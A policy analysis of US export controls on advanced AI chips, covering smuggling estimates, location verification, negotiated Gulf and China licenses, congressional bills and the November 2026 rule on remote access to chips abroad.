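Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the scale of smuggling from scattered evidence. Smuggling would seriously undermine American policy at the high end of that range, but would be only a minor problem at the low end.

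Prosecutions confirm that the trade exists but cover only part of it. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 per chip, that amounts to a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for one year. Prosecutors said that others caught in the same investigation had relabeled Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York alleged that another group had set up dummy servers to fool auditors after sending the real ones to China.

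If that allegation is true, counting boxes is not enough. Inspectors have to switch on the machines, or at least a random sample of them, and check their identities. These cases suggest that smugglers prepare for inspections, but they are poor evidence of how approved operators would behave, because they involved resellers and intermediaries rather than data centers that had passed a VEU review.

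### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification would show roughly where a chip is between visits. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 150 kilometers away.

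Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in a data center just across the border in Malaysia. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, a smuggler could not make its reply arrive in less than 25 milliseconds. Network congestion can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be, so a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a reason to test again or visit. The method needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centers.

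The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Thiergart and colleagues call for identity keys built into AI chips during manufacturing, along with protection against tampering. Both would make this harder.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly by timing the chip's replies. The demonstration shows that the technique can work with cooperative customers. It is harder to know whether it would work against people trying to defeat it, and even a perfect version would address only the diversion of chips.

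### Too strict for ordinary clouds, too weak for the best models

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a data center that only ran customer-service chatbots needed nearly the same baseline security as one that held the weights of a leading model. National VEUs had a particularly good reason to object, because they could not keep controlled weights in data centers they owned and ran but still had to meet a standard designed largely to keep data secret.

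Network security also supports the checks on remote access, because an intruder who takes over a cloud company's account system can create fake customers or erase logs. This justifies protecting such systems well, but it is harder to see why it would justify requiring all of FedRAMP High for every approved data center.

Others would say BIS asked for too little where the stakes were highest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because it requires counterintelligence support and other help that only governments can provide. Companies also have little reason to try, since each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. The faster access to chips that came with VEU status is unlikely to justify the cost of defenses against the world's best intelligence services.

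Experts disagree even about the merits of particular measures. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts over limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

The two complaints are compatible, and both support matching security requirements to what a data center holds. All approved operators could face rules on inventory, shipping and customer checks, with much tougher requirements for the few that store the most capable models. BIS partly did this by writing separate rules for controlled weights and restricting where operators could keep them. In November 2026, however, it removed the export classification that defined those weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

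NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the catalog FedRAMP is based on, has since begun work on AI data center security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft voluntary framework that covers threats such as malicious insiders, compromised chip firmware and attackers who share a machine with their victim. It also covers interception of traffic between data centers that train a model together, which the BIS standards did not single out. NIST has left buildings, supply chains and personnel to a related project.

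## Choosing what to use instead: negotiated licenses, exemptions and limits on remote access

After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government kept approving large exports of AI chips and kept attaching conditions to some of them. It negotiated licenses one by one, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on who may rent chips abroad. Congress has considered exempting trusted companies from licensing altogether. These routes differ in what a buyer has to do, or be, to get chips:

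| Route | What mainly earns access | Security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU | Being secure, with assurances from the host government | Published, and detailed from January 2025 |
| Licenses for Emirati and Saudi companies | A deal between governments | Mostly unpublished |
| Licenses for Nvidia's H200 in China | Settling for an older chip | Checks on the buyer's own customers |
| Exemptions in bills before Congress | Being American and secure | Standards for the exempt company |
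| November 2026 rule | Not serving Chinese companies on a large scale and, in five countries, being American | Customer checks and reporting |

### Deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The model for the Gulf deals predates the Data Center VEU. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). US officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese suppliers, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement," a contract between them that they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits them to follow US rules on trade and security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek penalties for breaches through arbitration in London.

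Later that year, BIS licensed chips for a data center that Microsoft operated in the UAE. Axios reported that the license required Microsoft to keep out people from arms-embargoed countries and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. This restriction was broader than the staffing rule BIS wrote a month later for Data Center VEUs, which let in some former employees of private Chinese companies after extra vetting.

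Microsoft has since disclosed that licenses from the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that licenses from September 2025 added the equivalent of 60,400 more. The total is equal in computing power to about 26,000 H100s.

The Trump administration negotiated on a larger scale. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The White House said that the UAE promised in return to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to finance data centers in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE.

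In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Nvidia's published speeds imply a TPP of about 60,000 per chip, so each company could receive about 2.1 billion TPP. At that time, the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a National VEU to 1.58 billion TPP in a single country. Each company could therefore buy more through negotiation than the rule would have allowed even if the company had met all its security standards.

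Commerce said that both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. US export control law generally keeps license information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the terms resemble Supplement No. 10 or are much weaker. The government has not published inspection results either, so the public cannot check whether the companies are complying.

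David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that checking would be easy. The server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector could visit the data center and count them. Such inspections reasonably address worries about diversion, at least if inspectors also switch the machines on, but they don't address worries about remote access.

### The H200 and China

In January 2026, BIS began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The chip has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

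The policy sets security conditions, but few of them concern the data center. According to the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access, for example by companies that the export rules bar. Other conditions protect American buyers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not take foundry capacity away from American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before export.

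Pillsbury notes that the policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. The detour lets officials have the chips tested and lets the government collect the 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed the same week on certain chips passing through.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the logic of the VEU program, which excluded operators in China however good their security was. Under the H200 policy, an operator in China can get a license with customer checks that it carries out itself, in a country where US officials have had trouble getting into approved sites. BIS could reply that it is relying on the limit on the chip's performance, because a slower chip needs less protection. That is true of any single chip, but a buyer can make up some of the difference by ordering more.

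### Bills that would exempt trusted companies

Congress came closest to reviving the idea behind the VEU in two bills about China. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern. It would also have let "trusted United States persons," companies that met security standards and other criteria, send chips to data centers outside the countries of concern without a license. Microsoft, which stood to benefit from both provisions, publicly supported the bill, and Nvidia opposed it. Negotiators dropped the act from the final defense bill that December.

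The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the House the same month, had a similar exemption. Its main purpose was to let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to countries of concern, much as it can with major arms sales.

Unlike Universal VEU status, neither exemption would have limited the share of its computing power that a company could place in each country. But only American companies could have used them. A Japanese or Emirati operator could apply for VEU status based on its security, but under these bills it would still have needed a license or an American partner to own the chips.

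WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had got the act into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling.

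On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three export control bills to the defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the exemption for trusted companies had survived.

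### From due diligence to a license requirement

When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it gave exporters guidance on spotting suspicious buyers. One warning sign was a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering. Another was a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. BIS advised exporters to find out who owned each customer and where its parent company was based.

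In the guidance, BIS also said that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This did not restrict most commercial rentals, which was consistent with BIS's older view that the EAR did not cover cloud computing because the customer receives no hardware, software code or controlled technology.

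The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also created uncertainty about shipping chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. About a year later, BIS issued guidance saying it would enforce license requirements for companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

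The rule of November 19, 2026 went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license before sending advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

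BIS regulated the movement of the chip based on how someone will use it, a method it has long applied to goods bound for weapons programs. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The EAR also count a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a transfer. A data center in Japan that starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company two years after its chips arrived therefore needs a license, even though no chip has moved. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule materially narrows the older position on cloud services without overturning it.

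Because the requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

Data centers that were already serving such customers on a large scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. This spares online retailers and social media companies, but the same chips can train a language model, so a data center operator relying on the exemption needs some way of knowing what its tenant is running.

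### What counts as "significant"

The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP. For Nvidia's H100, the limit works out as follows:

- The chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
- Its TPP is therefore about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.
- 12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is about 760 chips.

That is 95 servers with eight chips each, drawing about 1 megawatt. With the B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

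A cluster that size is far too small to train a frontier model. If 760 H100s ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS formerly controlled a model's weights. But if running one copy of a leading model takes a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues estimate, a Chinese company could run perhaps 20 copies at one data center without triggering the rule.

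A customer might also split its business among several data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected data centers could apparently each rent out 750 H100s, 7,500 in total, and all stay below the limit. This would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished one. The law firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

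The rule does not address the theft of model weights. In most allied countries, an operator with poor physical security and careless staff can receive any number of chips as long as it does not serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

BIS also restored earlier license requirements for many countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In these last five countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no license if the exporter files reports. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first reporting cycle began on December 1.

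The exclusion means that two neighboring data centers in Malaysia can face different rules. An American cloud company can receive chips without a license, while a Malaysian company with better guards and stricter customer checks has to apply for one. The argument for this difference is that American companies are hard to impersonate and easier to punish, because they have assets and executives within reach of US courts. But nationality is a crude guide to smuggling risk. For example, the businessman who pleaded guilty to a scheme involving $160 million of Nvidia chips ran a company in Texas.

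BIS is also pressing governments, saying it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Host governments gave assurances under the VEU program so that their companies could get faster access, but now they have to worry about losing access their companies already have.

### What happened to the Data Center VEU

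The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center VEU separately from the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule could have either restored the original program or ended both versions.

Supplement No. 10, which contains the detailed security standards, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. The November rule amends part 748, which contains both the supplement and section 748.15, the section that set out the program. BIS says the November rule formally rescinds the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster says it removes "most of" that rule. Gayed's newsletter reports that BIS deleted the framework from section 748.15, which would mean that the 2024 version is gone too. This is plausible, but neither BIS's summary nor the law firm's list of main changes mentions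 the Data Center VEU.

There is no public sign that BIS ever approved a data center under either version, though an approval would have required BIS to add the operator to the list in the regulations. Operators had little time to apply, because BIS replaced the original program after 15 weeks and dropped the replacement four months later.

### For and against deciding case by case

The best argument for negotiating each license is that the United States can win concessions a published standard could not, such as UAE financing for data centers in America. Officials can also tailor the terms to the buyer, as they did when they barred Chinese companies' staff from Microsoft's site, and they can hold back later shipments if a buyer breaks its promises. The Trump administration has relied on this approach in the Gulf and in China, and BIS chose case-by-case review again for remote access.

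But bargaining can delay exports for reasons unrelated to security. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Nvidia's sales to the UAE had stalled because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalize their investments in the United States first. Data center companies cannot plan around such delays. BIS recognized the value of predictability in 2024, when it offered operators predictable exports as a reward for good security.

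Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials got a good deal, or why they made it. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that an Emirati investment firm had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a company tied to the Trump family, shortly before the White House agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of chips. The firm's chairman also chairs G42. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Officials could have cited published criteria in response to the suspicion, though such criteria would not have prevented it.

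Political pressure can tighten controls as well as loosen them. As Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, publicly pressed him over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Two months later, BIS issued its remote access rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. BIS normally writes export controls, but it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written this rule.

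However, standing approvals are not necessarily safer for companies. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, had passed a review to get general VEU status for their plants in China and had built their plans around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took that status away with 120 days' notice. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. The companies later received one-year approvals.
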